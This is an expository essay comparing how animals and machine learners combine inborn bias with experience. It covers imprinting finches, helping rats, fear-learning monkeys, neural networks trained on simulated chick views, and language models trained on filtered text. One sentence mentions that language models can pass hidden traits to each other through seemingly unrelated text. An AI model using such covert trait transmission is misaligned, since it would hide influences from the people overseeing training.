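Bischof and Clayton infer that imprinting has two steps. A young male first learns to prefer mates like his parents, and his first courtship then either confirms this preference or allows a new one to replace it. They also cite two studies, one of them by Immelmann and colleagues, in which two 20-minute sessions with females of both species were often enough to prevent a later change in preference. So a choice test can alter the disposition it is meant to measure.

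Immelmann had some contrary evidence. Seven males that joined groups of zebra finches on or after day 40, before any choice test, still preferred Bengalese females. But the males in that experiment spent 7 to 122 days in the groups, so some may have left before they were old enough to court.

Small differences in upbringing also mattered. When Bischof and Clayton compared brothers from the same nest, the one that begged more from its Bengalese parents, and got more food from them, developed a stronger preference for Bengalese females. Two chicks can therefore have different experiences in the same environment, partly because they behave differently.

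### Rats that helped the strain they knew

The finches' own species had an advantage when both species raised them. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, looked for a similar advantage in whom rats help. They placed one rat in an arena and another in a narrow plastic tube at the centre, with a door that the free rat could open from outside. If the free rat had not opened the door within 40 minutes, an experimenter opened it halfway. They ran one session a day for 12 days, or 13 for the fostered rats. A rat counted as an "opener" if it opened the door at least three times, including on two days in a row.

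The free rats were all males of the white Sprague-Dawley strain. The rats in the tube were either Sprague-Dawley or Long-Evans, a strain with black and white fur.

| Free rat's experience | Rat in the tube | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with the rat in the tube | Sprague-Dawley cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lived only with its own strain | Sprague-Dawley stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Lived only with its own strain | Long-Evans stranger | 4 of 16 |
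| Lived with the rat in the tube | Long-Evans cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Lived for about two weeks with a different Long-Evans rat | Long-Evans stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Grew up with Long-Evans rats | Long-Evans stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Grew up with Long-Evans rats | Sprague-Dawley stranger | 1 of 8 |

Living with a single Long-Evans rat was enough to make most rats help Long-Evans strangers, although the first three groups might suggest that rats are born with a bias towards their own strain. The free rats were already 8 to 11 weeks old when testing began, so this effect did not depend on experience in infancy. Sessions with a Long-Evans stranger in the tube did not have the same effect, even though the two rats always shared the arena after the door opened.

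The last two groups test the supposed inborn bias more directly. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues moved Sprague-Dawley pups into Long-Evans litters within about a day of birth. They put two in each litter and usually removed one about six days later, before the pups' eyes opened. As adults, most of the fostered rats that met Long-Evans strangers helped them, but only one of the eight that met Sprague-Dawley strangers did. That rat had spent 11 days with another Sprague-Dawley pup, longer than any of the others, and was the only one to have seen such a pup after its own eyes opened.

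Each fostered rat could also see and smell its own body, but this did not lead it to help its own strain. Gottlieb's ducklings, by contrast, learned what they needed from their own voices.

The comparison between the two fostered groups is the fairest, because all the rats in it had a similar upbringing. But it is statistically weak, because each group had only eight rats. The paper reports a 4% probability that a difference this large would arise by chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives about 12%.

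The difference between fostered and ordinary rats is much clearer, since 1 of 8 fostered rats helped Sprague-Dawley strangers, compared with 10 of 12 ordinary rats. However, fostering may have had other effects. The fostered rats spent more time in the corners of an open arena, about 33 seconds a minute compared with 25, which suggests that they were more anxious. Those that learned to open the door also started later, on about day 8 rather than day 4 or 5. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment needed a control group of rats fostered by their own strain. Anxiety would not explain why most fostered rats helped Long-Evans strangers, but it could have made the contrast with ordinary rats larger.

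It is also debatable whether opening the door counts as helping, since it gives the free rat company. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think the rats wanted to end the other rat's distress, and cite their own earlier work, which excluded a desire for company as the explanation. The main finding would hold with either motive, because experience would still have determined whose door the rats opened.

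The evidence from other laboratories is mixed. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review of research on helping and sharing, reports that four of seven studies found an effect of strain or familiarity. It also describes work by Breton and colleagues in which adult rats favoured their own group but adolescents did not. If this finding holds, a young rat that treats all others alike may still become a selective adult, so testing only young rats could give the wrong forecast.

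### Monkeys that learned to fear snakes but not flowers

Michael Cook and Susan Mineka studied whether monkeys learn to fear some things more readily than others. Rhesus monkeys from the wild fear snakes, but most of those raised in a laboratory do not. A laboratory monkey quickly develops an intense fear of snakes if it watches another monkey react to one in terror. So the fear is not a predisposition in the way a chick's liking for faces is. But monkeys might still learn it more readily than other fears, which would be an inductive bias.

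People seem to have a bias like this. After researchers pair pictures with electric shocks, people's sweat responses tend to fade more slowly for snakes than for flowers, although some studies have failed to find the difference. But everyone in these studies has already heard about snakes, whereas laboratory monkeys have not. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) studied such monkeys and could also make sure that two groups received equally frightening lessons.

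They filmed two monkeys that were terrified of a live snake and a large toy one. They then edited the films so that the monkeys appeared to be reacting to a smaller toy snake in one version and to artificial flowers in the other. Both versions showed the same frightened behaviour. In short scenes between the fearful ones, the monkeys reached calmly over wooden blocks to get food.

Twenty-two laboratory monkeys watched one version or the other in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Before and after the sessions, the experimenters put food behind a clear open box containing a toy snake, flowers or a block. They timed how long the monkey took to reach over the box, up to a minute, and counted signs of fear such as grimacing and clutching the cage.

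Neither group was afraid at first. After the films, the monkeys that had seen fear of snakes hesitated much longer before reaching over toy snakes than over blocks, and showed more distress. The monkeys that had seen the same fear directed at flowers still reached over the flowers without hesitation.

In the second experiment, 20 monkeys watched films with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. One group saw a monkey fear the crocodile and stay calm with the rabbit, and the other saw the reverse. Only the first group became afraid, and only of the crocodile. The second group had seen just as much fear and just as much of the crocodile, but did not learn to fear it, because their films paired the fear with the rabbit. Watching a frightened monkey is therefore not enough to make an animal nervous about anything like a reptile.

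Monkeys notice and remember flowers well enough to learn from them, even though they did not learn to fear them. In an earlier experiment, which Cook and Mineka summarise in the same paper, monkeys learned about as quickly when flowers on video signalled food as when toy snakes did.

### Where the monkeys' bias came from

Cook and Mineka argue that the bias very probably evolved, because the monkeys had no experience of snakes, crocodiles, flowers or rabbits. But Lehrman's objection to isolation experiments applies here too. The monkeys were between 4 and 17 years old and had years of experience with other things. A monkey that has lived safely among furry companions might be slow to fear a furry toy rabbit. Flowers, unlike snakes, may also have resembled something harmless. Cook and Mineka themselves call for stricter tests, and suggest using turtles, which are reptiles but were presumably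 never a danger to monkeys.

The experiments also don't show which features of the toy reptiles matter. People tend to fear animals they find slimy, quick or unpredictable, but the toys were dry and motionless. The monkeys may have an inherited picture of a reptile, or they may respond to something simpler, such as a long, low shape.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the main result suggests. Cook and Mineka also ran the first experiment's tests in a second apparatus, but left out the details, partly because some of the differences fell just short of statistical significance. And learning from video may not be typical of how monkeys learn. *Adult Rhesus Monkeys do not Copy the Choices of a Conspecific* (Nasrini, 2021) reports that adult rhesus monkeys did not imitate choices they saw another monkey make on video. That was a different task, and monkeys in the fear experiments clearly learned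 something about snakes and crocodiles from the films. But they might have learned to fear flowers more readily from a live monkey that was terrified of them than from a film of one.

Even so, the bias seems to be large. In 1993, Mineka and Cook reported that monkeys acquired a significant fear of snakes after one session of watching a frightened monkey. Twelve sessions did not produce a significant fear of flowers. If the sessions were comparable, monkeys would need more than 12 times as much of this experience to learn a fear of flowers, if they could learn it at all. Adding sessions might not work, since the monkeys' behaviour had stopped changing by the fourth session.

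### Why rats and monkeys gave different answers

The rats helped strains they had lived with and not others, and showed no sign of a bias towards their own strain. The monkeys became afraid only after experiencing another's fear, but a bias of their own determined which of two equally frightening lessons had an effect. One could conclude that animals learn whom to help from experience alone, while evolution restricts what they can learn to fear.

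But the rats' options were two strains of the same species, while the monkeys' options were as different as a snake and a flower. Rats that grew up with guinea pigs might not learn to help guinea pigs, and monkeys might learn to fear one kind of snake as easily as another. Experience may determine the target when the learner treats the options as similar, with bias mattering more as the options become less alike.

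The finches fit this explanation fairly well. Bengalese and zebra finches are similar enough that a male will court whichever species raised him, but different enough that he usually prefers his own species when he has had a parent of each. In that case, knowing only which species fed him would not be enough to predict his choice.

A researcher who knew only what the monkeys had watched would have made a worse mistake by expecting the two groups to become equally afraid. To predict the monkeys' fears, the researcher would also have had to know how readily monkeys learn to fear each object, which Cook and Mineka found out only by trying to teach them both fears. Training data can be a poor guide to its effect on language models as well, since they can pass hidden traits to one another through text that appears unrelated to those traits.

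## Machines trained on what the chicks saw

Cook and Mineka found their monkeys' bias by giving similar learners equally frightening lessons about different things. Researchers who work with machines can also give very different learners the same experience. Justin Wood's laboratory has done this since 2021 with the visual experience of its chicks. In a *digital twin experiment*, researchers train an artificial learner in a simulation of the environment where an animal grew up.

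Vision programs seem to need far more data than animals do. They typically learn from millions of photographs of thousands of kinds of thing, while the chicks in Wood's 2013 experiment learned to recognise an object from new angles after a week with that object alone. But as Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, the program and the chick differ in both how they learn and what they see. The program may learn less from each image, or a collection of photographs may be worse material than a week with one object. Researchers can isolate the effect of the learner by giving both the same experience, and the effect of the data by giving two copies of one program different experiences.

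### Building the twin

Most of these studies copy the 2013 experiment. For their 2024 study, Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in Unity, software for making video games, and put a virtual chick in it with a camera on its head. The virtual chick walked to a random spot while looking at the object. It then turned its head 30 degrees each way around three axes, which took about 9.5 seconds, and walked to another spot. The camera recorded up to 80,000 small images for each version of the experiment.

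The researchers then trained an artificial neural network on these images. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the network's connections. The training was *self-supervised*, meaning the images had no labels identifying what they showed.

After training, they froze the network's connections and recorded new images while the virtual screens showed the chicks' test objects. To find out whether the two objects could be told apart from the network's numbers, they added a *readout*, a simple classifier that weighs the numbers and picks one object or the other. They gave the readout the right answers during its training. In the standard test, they trained it on 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and tested it on the twelfth. In a harder test, they trained it on one range and tested it on the other 11.

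The twin reproduces what was visible in the chamber, but not any particular chick's view of it. The virtual chick could not see its own feet or wings, and it spent much of its time looking straight at the object. At ten images a second, its 80,000 images amount to only a little over two hours of experience, while a real chick awake half the time would take in about three million images in its first week.

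### Networks that solved the viewpoint task

In *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Pak and Wood (2021) used a virtual chamber to predict the chicks' choices. However, they trained their networks on both objects from all 12 viewpoint ranges, far more than a chick saw before its tests.

In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) matched the chicks' experience more closely by giving each network 10,000 images of one object from one range of viewpoints. The networks were *convolutional*, meaning that they detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image. This inductive bias is useful because a pattern such as a corner can appear anywhere in an image.

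The chicks had scored 79% when they saw their object from the familiar viewpoint and 69% from new ones. When the readout learned from ten ranges of viewpoint, networks trained by all three self-supervised methods did at least as well as the chicks. When it learned from only one or two, the two *contrastive* methods still did as well as the chicks. These methods alter each image in two ways, such as by cropping it or changing its colours, and train the network to produce similar numbers for both versions. For comparison, Lee and colleagues also tested a network trained on millions of labelled photographs, and in the hardest test it scored only 4.9 percentage points higher than the chicks.

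These networks had two kinds of help that a chick might lack, the convolutional design and the altered images. In 2023, Pandey, Wood and Wood, in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, did without both. They used transformers, which have to learn how the parts of an image relate to each other, and they used time as the training signal. Their method treats images close together in time as views of one thing, much as the trace rule does for a brain cell. For each image, training reduces this quantity:

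loss = −log(closeness to the next two images ÷ closeness to all other images in the batch)

The closeness of two images is e^(similarity ÷ 0.5), and the formula adds up the closeness of all the images concerned. Suppose the batch has ten other images, including the next two. If the network gives all ten the same similarity to the present image, the fraction is 2/10 and the loss is about 1.6. If it gives the next two a similarity of 1 and the other eight a similarity of 0, the fraction rises to about 0.65 and the loss falls to about 0.43.

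The transformers did about as well as the chicks or better, although the smallest one did worse than the others. A convolutional network trained with the same signal scored 7.3 points higher than the transformers.

Pandey and colleagues also tried a test without labels, which is closer to what the chicks faced. They trained a second network to redraw the rearing images from the transformer's numbers, and then had it redraw both test objects. They counted the object that the second network redrew more accurately as the transformer's choice. This was the imprinted object in 62.1% of comparisons, so the transformer could still pass, though its score was not far above the 50% expected by chance.

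### Visual systems as space-time fitters

The 2024 study tested many more networks. Convolutional networks trained by five methods that ignored time averaged between 68.5% and 82.6% in the standard test. Pandey and colleagues also tested untrained networks. One with 10 layers scored 60.1%, and one with 34 layers scored 76.1%, higher than the chicks' 69% from new viewpoints. A convolutional design and a readout given the right answers are evidently enough to pass this test without any rearing.

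How much a network improves is therefore better evidence of learning. The best method raised the 10-layer network's score from 60.1% to 88.9%, but raised the 34-layer network's by only 4.2 points. A four-layer network scored 52.5% before training, close to chance, and 77.2% after training with time as the signal, so most of its ability must have come from the images of a single object in a white box.

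From these results, Pandey and colleagues propose that visual systems are *space-time fitters*. According to this theory, a newborn's visual system has an enormous number of adjustable connections and no knowledge of objects. Those connections gradually adjust to fit the patterns in what the animal sees, including which views tend to follow which. The process has no plan, just as natural selection fits a species to its surroundings without one. Seeing one object can be enough because a moving animal gets thousands of different views of it.

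To check whether the bare chamber was a handicap, they trained the same kinds of network on video from head-mounted cameras that adults wore during everyday activities. Scores were broadly similar, although seven of the 11 networks did reliably better with the everyday video. Two did better with the chamber video, and two did equally well with both.

Pandey and colleagues, who include Wood, now reject his 2013 conclusion that chicks hatch with machinery for invariant recognition. They argue instead that chicks hatch with general machinery for learning from time. The simulations support rejecting the earlier conclusion because they show that the task could be learned from what the chicks saw, though the chicks may still have been born with the ability. But methods that ignored time also succeeded at the task, so it does little to show that time matters. The evidence for that comes mainly from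 experiments that changed how things moved, such as the one with rats raised on scrambled films.

### Taking away the chick's movements

A simulation also allows kinds of rearing that are impossible with live animals. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, changed how the virtual chick moved. Its only object had two faces, each with its own colour and shape. After training, they showed the networks 16 objects that combined four shapes with four colours. The shape score measures how similar the network's numbers were for objects of the same shape, and the colour score does the same for objects of the same colour. These are the average scores for a medium-sized transformer and a convolutional network, both of which used time as the training signal:

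| Training | Transformer: shape, colour | Convolutional network: shape, colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07, 0.90 | 0.18, 0.78 |
| The virtual chick walked around and moved its head | 0.84, 0.06 | 0.97, 0.03 |
| It walked around but did not turn its head to look about | 0.27, 0.23 | 0.96, 0.03 |
| It jumped from place to place without walking | 0.27, 0.23 | 0.96, 0.02 |
| The images came in random order | 0.36, 0.48 | 0.14, 0.84 |

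Both networks started out grouping objects by colour and learned to group them by shape if the virtual chick moved freely. Without head movements or walking, the transformer stopped relying on colour but did not learn to rely on shape. The convolutional network hardly needed these movements and failed only when the images were out of order. So which experiences are necessary for seeing shape may depend on what the learner starts with.

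Chance also affected the outcome. In one condition, the virtual chick could jump from side to side but could not move toward or away from the object. Pandey and colleagues trained ten small transformers on the images from this condition, and four learned to group objects by shape. When the chick could move freely, nine out of ten did. The networks within each set had the same design and the same surroundings, so even someone who understood both perfectly could have predicted only the odds that a particular network would group objects by shape.

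The training procedure also helped the transformers in this study. It altered the images at random, including their colours, which trains a network to give colour little weight. When Pandey and colleagues trained transformers on head-camera video without any alterations, the networks still grouped objects by colour. When random colour changes were the only alteration, they grouped objects by shape instead. Part of their preference for shape therefore came from the training procedure rather than the video.

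Pandey and colleagues suggest that eyes may do the same job. The human retina detects colour best near its centre, so they passed the head-camera video through a filter that kept colour only in a small central area. All but the smallest transformers then learned to group objects by shape. When this simple filter kept colour in a much larger area, they still grouped objects by colour. This could help explain human vision, but it is less clear that it explains the chicks' vision, because most of the light-sensitive cells in a chicken's retina detect colour.

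The laboratory has since given the body a larger role in its theory. In a Frankfurt talk, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, Samantha Wood (2026) argued that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when a general-purpose network is coupled with a specialised body.

### Agents that had to find their own way

The networks described so far only received images, and a script moved the camera. A chick, however, decides where to go, and experimenters can infer what it recognises only from where it stands. Pak and colleagues therefore built virtual chicks that controlled their own movements. They trained these agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. The agents were rewarded for novelty, which in one version meant seeing things they had failed to predict.

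They trained 312 agents for a million steps each, and some developed something like imprinting. When one screen showed the familiar object and the other was blank, the agents spent an average of 59% of their time by the object, and the chicks 88%. Every chick reliably preferred its object, but only 37% of the agents did. The agents were rewarded for novelty, and in a white room a moving object is probably the hardest thing to predict, which would explain why some stayed near it.

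In both the chicks' and the agents' recognition tests, the unfamiliar object usually looked more like the training images than the familiar one did. Eighty-seven percent of the chicks reliably chose the familiar object, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents reliably chose the unfamiliar one, which suggests that their recognition depended on viewpoint. The remaining agents, about three quarters, had no reliable preference.

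It is unclear how much of this was a failure of recognition. A chick is attached to its object, but an agent rewarded for novelty has no obvious reason to prefer the familiar one. In the benchmark's public version, Pak and colleagues also include trials that show both objects from the same viewpoint, which would help distinguish agents that match pictures from agents that approach either object without preference.

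### Agents that followed the background

Garimella and colleagues rewarded each agent at every step with the share of its view that its object filled, so an agent earned 0.25 when its object took up a quarter of the view. This reward worked much better, and 170 out of 180 agents, across six kinds, learned to approach their object.

The agents then took the test in which chicks had to recognise an object on a new background. All the chicks had succeeded, but none of the agents did. When the backgrounds gave no clue, because both were familiar or both were new, the agents did no better than chance. They still failed when Garimella and colleagues tried larger visual networks, a form of memory, ten times as much training, and a filter that imitated the retina by passing on only changes in brightness. Agents also failed with visual networks that other researchers had already trained on large collections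 of images, including Segment Anything, which was designed to pick out objects.

The reward probably explains much of this. During training, the object and its background were always on the same screen, so an agent that approached the background received as much reward as one that approached the object. The reward therefore did not favour the disposition the researchers wanted over the other. The chicks' experience was just as ambiguous, but they went to the object, so they had an inductive bias that the agents lacked.

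Garimella and colleagues suspect that the chicks' bias involves motion. They tried to build in such a bias with a filter for changes in brightness, but this would isolate the object only while the agent stood still, because the background also moves across the agent's view when it walks or turns. They tested a limited number of designs and have made the benchmark public so that others can try more.

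### Why the networks passed and the agents failed

The networks and agents saw similar chambers but differed in what they were trained to do, how they gathered their views and how researchers tested them.

The test seems to matter most. A readout given the right answers can pick out any of the network's numbers that distinguish the two objects, so it shows whether the information is there. A chick or an agent has to use the right information without being told which it is. When Garimella and colleagues examined the visual networks that others had trained, they found that parts of them separated the object from the background. The agents had this information but did not learn to act on it.

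The training objective affects which information a model uses. Contrastive training rewards a network for treating different views of a scene as alike, which is close to what the viewpoint test measures. An agent's training rewards it only for reaching the right place, and in a chamber with one object it can get there without recognising the object from new angles.

Poorer views are a less convincing explanation. Pak and colleagues' agents could not tilt their heads, and they chose what to look at. But they used convolutional networks, which learned shape in the 2025 study even without head movements. Garimella and colleagues also tried pretraining the visual networks on simulated chick views, but this did not help.

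A useful next step would be to take the visual network out of an agent that failed and test it with a labelled readout. The score would show whether the agent had never learned to tell the objects apart or could tell them apart but did not use the difference.

### Do matching scores mean matching mechanisms?

A network that scores as well as a chick may still work differently. Convolutional networks and transformers both passed the viewpoint task, as did networks that used time and networks that didn't. One network passed after being trained without *backpropagation*, the usual way of sending error signals back through a network and a method brains probably cannot use. These networks can't all be correct accounts of how a chick learns.

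Patterns of errors are more informative than average scores. Pandey and colleagues compared scores across the 12 ranges of viewpoint and found that the chicks mostly had trouble with the same ones. All but one of the networks trained with time matched the chicks' average pattern about as well as a typical chick did. However, some viewpoints might be hard for almost any learner, for example because they hide most of the object. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far the chicks and networks use the same procedure, and that both might recognise small parts of an object instead of its whole shape.

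Shared failures can be better evidence. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* reports a digital twin of the line-drawing experiments. Like the chicks, transformers trained with a time-based objective learned to recognise objects when reared with normal objects but not when reared with line drawings. Convolutional networks learned from both, so although they had done better on the viewpoint task, they were worse models of the chicks. This is only one contrast, though, and the chicks may have failed partly because of weak attachment, which cannot explain the transformers' failure.

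The chicks also resembled each other much more than the agents did. Pak and colleagues' agents developed a wide variety of behaviours, even when they had the same design and surroundings. A good model of chicks would have to reproduce both their average score and their consistency.

In all these studies, the researchers trained the machines already knowing what the chicks had done. A harder test would be to predict what chicks will do before raising them. For example, researchers could simulate a chamber so narrow that a chick could walk towards its object and away from it but not around it. If transformers and convolutional networks learned different things there, the researchers could publish both predictions and then raise chicks in a real chamber of the same shape.

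## Language models trained on text with constructions removed

Justin Wood's laboratory gave machines roughly the same experience as its chicks and compared what they learned. Researchers studying language models more often change the training text, because text is easier to edit than a rearing chamber. They delete a construction from the text, train a model from scratch, and test whether it has learned the construction anyway.

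*Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) calls this method *filtered-corpus training*. It distinguishes *direct evidence* for a construction, which is training examples of that construction, from *indirect evidence*, which is examples of other things from which a learner could infer it. For example, an English learner who has never seen the word "unfollow" can work out its meaning from "follow" and "undo". If a model learns a construction after the filter has removed every example of it, the model must have used indirect evidence, helped by whatever inductive bias it has.

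To test the model, a researcher checks whether it gives a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. This test doesn't depend on motivation, whereas a chick may be able to tell two things apart but have no motive to show it.

### A beautiful five days

English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", with the number first and no "a" before a plural noun. They also accept "a beautiful five days", which breaks both patterns. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether a model could learn this construction without any examples of it in its training data. They used a corpus of 100 million words, an amount a person could realistically encounter. A search program found 2,448 such phrases in it, or about one in every 4,700 utterances.

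The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. Each had four damaged versions. One swapped the adjective and the number ("a five beautiful days"), and the others left out the article, the adjective or the number. The model passed an item only if it scored the good phrase above all four damaged ones, using this score:

score = (log probability of the phrase in the model − log probability from word frequencies alone) ÷ length of the phrase

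The subtraction keeps a phrase from scoring badly just because its words are rare.

Models trained on the whole corpus passed about 70% of the items, and models trained without the 2,448 phrases passed 47%. A model that scored the five versions at random would put the good one first 20% of the time, so 47% is high for a phrase the model had never seen. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, the probability of winning four independent coin tosses, but the four comparisons are not independent because they all involve the same good phrase.

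The search program could have missed some examples, although it found 17 of the 18 in a final hand-checked sample. To test how much models could learn from a few missed examples, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the phrases with versions in a wrong word order and left the rest in the corpus. The change had almost no effect on the models' scores. They concluded that missed examples do not explain the 47%, although the more than 2,000 correct phrases still in the corpus could have offset the effect of the wrong ones.

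They also changed every such phrase to a wrong order, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text passed 37% of the test items in the wrong order, which they had seen, and about 43% in the correct order, which they had not. Something else in ordinary English must have favoured the correct order. Models that had never seen the construction also learned a finer restriction on it. They gave low scores to phrases like "a blue five pencils", which people dislike because each pencil is blue separately.

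### Which other phrases carried the learning

Misra and Mahowald then removed related phrases as well, one kind at a time. Each time, they added other text from the corpus so that every model trained on the same amount.

| Removed along with "a beautiful five days" | Utterances removed | Effect on the score of the unseen phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
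| Phrases such as "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large drop |
| The same, plus sentences such as "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large drop |
| Enough text to make numbers as common as adjectives after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large drop |
| Random text containing none of the above | 571,874 | Little |

Sentences that treat a plural amount as one thing, as "6 months is" does, mattered much more than phrases like "the usual forty dollars", which made almost no difference even though they differ from the target only in their article. Resemblance to the target would therefore have been a poor way to predict which evidence mattered here.

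The drop in the fourth row has a more superficial explanation. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do in the corpus, so even a program that only counts short runs of words will favour "a beautiful" over "a five". Such a program also did worse when Misra and Mahowald balanced the two frequencies, but the other removals mostly did not affect it.

These later experiments report the average score of the good phrases, not how often a model ranked them above the damaged ones. A lower score means the model gave "a beautiful five days" a lower probability, but it might still have given "a five beautiful days" an even lower one.

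When the target phrases stayed in the corpus, removing related constructions hurt performance less. Misra and Mahowald also gave some models the half of the target phrases with the most varied words and others the more repetitive half, with about 1,224 phrases in each half. Models that saw more varied adjectives and nouns usually gave new phrases higher scores, but more varied numbers made little difference.

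### Fifteen filters and 160 models

One odd phrase might be a special case, so Patil and colleagues built 15 filters for different pieces of English grammar and applied them to a Wikipedia corpus. Each filter removed between one sentence in 10,000 and almost one in five. They trained five transformers and five LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, on each filtered corpus and on the full one. They tested all 160 models on pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, where random guessing would score 50%.

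One filter removed sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". A model could still learn that the verb agrees with "sketch" rather than "lights" by combining evidence from sentences with simpler subjects and from phrases like "a sketch of lights" elsewhere in a sentence.

Filtering lowered average accuracy on the removed construction by 4.6 percentage points for transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs. The filtered models averaged 69% and 67% on these tests, so they had lost roughly a fifth to a quarter of their advantage over guessing, though Patil and colleagues call the effect small.

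The losses were much larger on a few constructions. LSTMs lost 23 points on sentences like the one about the sketch, while transformers lost eight. On sentences with "ever" after "only", such as "Only Bill would ever complain", transformers lost 29 points and LSTMs lost seven. The two kinds of network evidently have different inductive biases, but neither was better overall at using indirect evidence.

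Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the damage from filtering. Filtering usually narrowed the gap between the probabilities of the good and bad sentences, but a model that began with a wide gap could lose much of it and still choose correctly.

### Invented words

In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) added material to a corpus, whereas the other studies had removed it, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They invented words, inserted sentences containing them up to 100 times, and tested whether a small model could use the words correctly in seven kinds of construction.

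Suppose the test is whether the model prefers "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". In the easiest condition, the training text contained the correct test sentence. In the middle condition, it contained a sentence with the same structure but different words, such as "wug is painting herself". In the hardest condition, it contained a sentence with different words and a different structure, such as "wug judges her work".

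Models generally learned from the test sentence itself, though some constructions took many repetitions. Sentences with the same structure helped in only four of the seven constructions, and sentences with a different structure rarely helped. They did harm in one case, transitive verbs, where many of the hardest training sentences ended with the invented verb, as in "what no prey can wug". The more of these the model saw, the worse it did at recognising that the verb needs an object. It had apparently learned what usually comes right after the verb rather than the structure of the sentence.

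The two groups use "direct" differently, which explains some of the disagreement. Oba and colleagues use the term only for the test sentence itself. Patil and colleagues count any example of the construction as direct evidence, so they would call many of the sentences in the middle condition direct.

The tasks also differ. A model trained on filtered text has seen "sketch" and "lights" in many other sentences and has to extend a rule to a new arrangement of familiar words. Oba and colleagues' model had to infer whether an unknown word was masculine or feminine, or singular or plural, from a handful of sentences. They also gave plural nouns no ending, which removed a useful clue. When they used pronounceable made-up nouns with ordinary plural endings, the models scored between 81% and 91% on three of the constructions before seeing the nouns at all. Their corpus was also much smaller, at 16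 million words. Their results are therefore better evidence that small models are slow to learn about new words than that models cannot use indirect evidence.

### What stops a model from saying "Tom laughed me"

All these experiments are about how a model comes to accept a sentence, but children also have to learn what not to say. English allows both "the water boiled" and "Dad boiled the water", so a child may reasonably try "Tom laughed me". Adults rarely correct such errors systematically, yet children stop making them.

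Linguists have two main explanations for how children learn not to say "Tom laughed me". According to *preemption*, a child who keeps hearing "Tom made me laugh" where "Tom laughed me" would have meant the same thing concludes that people avoid the second form. According to *entrenchment*, every ordinary use of "laugh", including "he laughed", is evidence against the unusual one. The two are hard to separate in children because a verb that is common in one construction is often common overall.

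Wang and colleagues separated them by training models on 26 million words of conversation between children and their carers. For each of six verbs, they removed either sentences like "made me laugh" or an equal number of other sentences with the verb. If preemption works, removing the "made me laugh" sentences should make sentences like "Tom laughed me" more probable, but for most verbs it made them less probable.

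The likely reason is that many verbs, including "boil", appear in both constructions. A model trained on both "she got the water to boil" and "she boiled the water" learns to associate the two constructions, so "made me laugh" makes the error "laughed me" slightly more probable. Wang and colleagues found further signs of this by testing models just before and after each batch of training text containing "made me laugh" or a similar sentence. The probabilities of the correct form and the error tended to rise or fall together.

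Preemption did appear, weakly, when all 7,452 sentences of this type were removed, for every verb. This also removed the evidence that linked the two constructions. The study covers one kind of error and one small model, and there was little evidence for some verbs ("smile" had only 15 relevant sentences). But it is a good example of a removal having the opposite effect from the one a sensible theory predicted.

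*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers measured how much less probable 14 pretrained models found unusual sentences, such as "donated the library the books", than the usual wording. This gap closely tracked human judgments, with a correlation of 0.79 in one model. It was also much wider for verbs with one dominant competing form than for equally common verbs without one. When they fine-tuned a model on text with different frequencies of the competing forms, the gap changed as preemption predicts.

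Wang and colleagues object to using the gap in improbability between an error and the correct form. For example, the error might have an improbability of 10 bits and the correct form 8, where each extra bit halves the probability. More practice with the correct form might lower its improbability to 6 bits. The gap would then double from 2 bits to 4, but the error would be as probable as before. The wider gap would show that the model had learned the correct form, not that it had learned to avoid the error.

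The objection is sound if the aim is to learn how a learner discovers that something is wrong. But the gap is probably more useful for predicting what a model will write, because the error competes with the correct form whenever the model generates text that could use either. A forecaster should decide which of the two to predict before choosing the measure.

### Searching the corpus for the evidence that mattered

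Misra and Mahowald could test only the related phrases they thought of. *Influence functions* offer a way to search without a theory. They estimate how much a given behaviour of a trained model would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less:

influence ≈ (sensitivity of the behaviour) × (curvature)⁻¹ × (push from the example)

The push is the direction in which the example would move each of the model's internal numbers. The sensitivity is how the behaviour changes when those numbers change slightly. The curvature is how strongly the rest of the training data constrains them. An example has a large influence if it pushes the numbers in a direction that affects the behaviour and that the rest of the data constrains only weakly. For a model with 67 million internal numbers, the full curvature would have more than four quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate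 it.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, applied the method to the 15 constructions that Patil and colleagues had filtered. For each construction, they set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained the model. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

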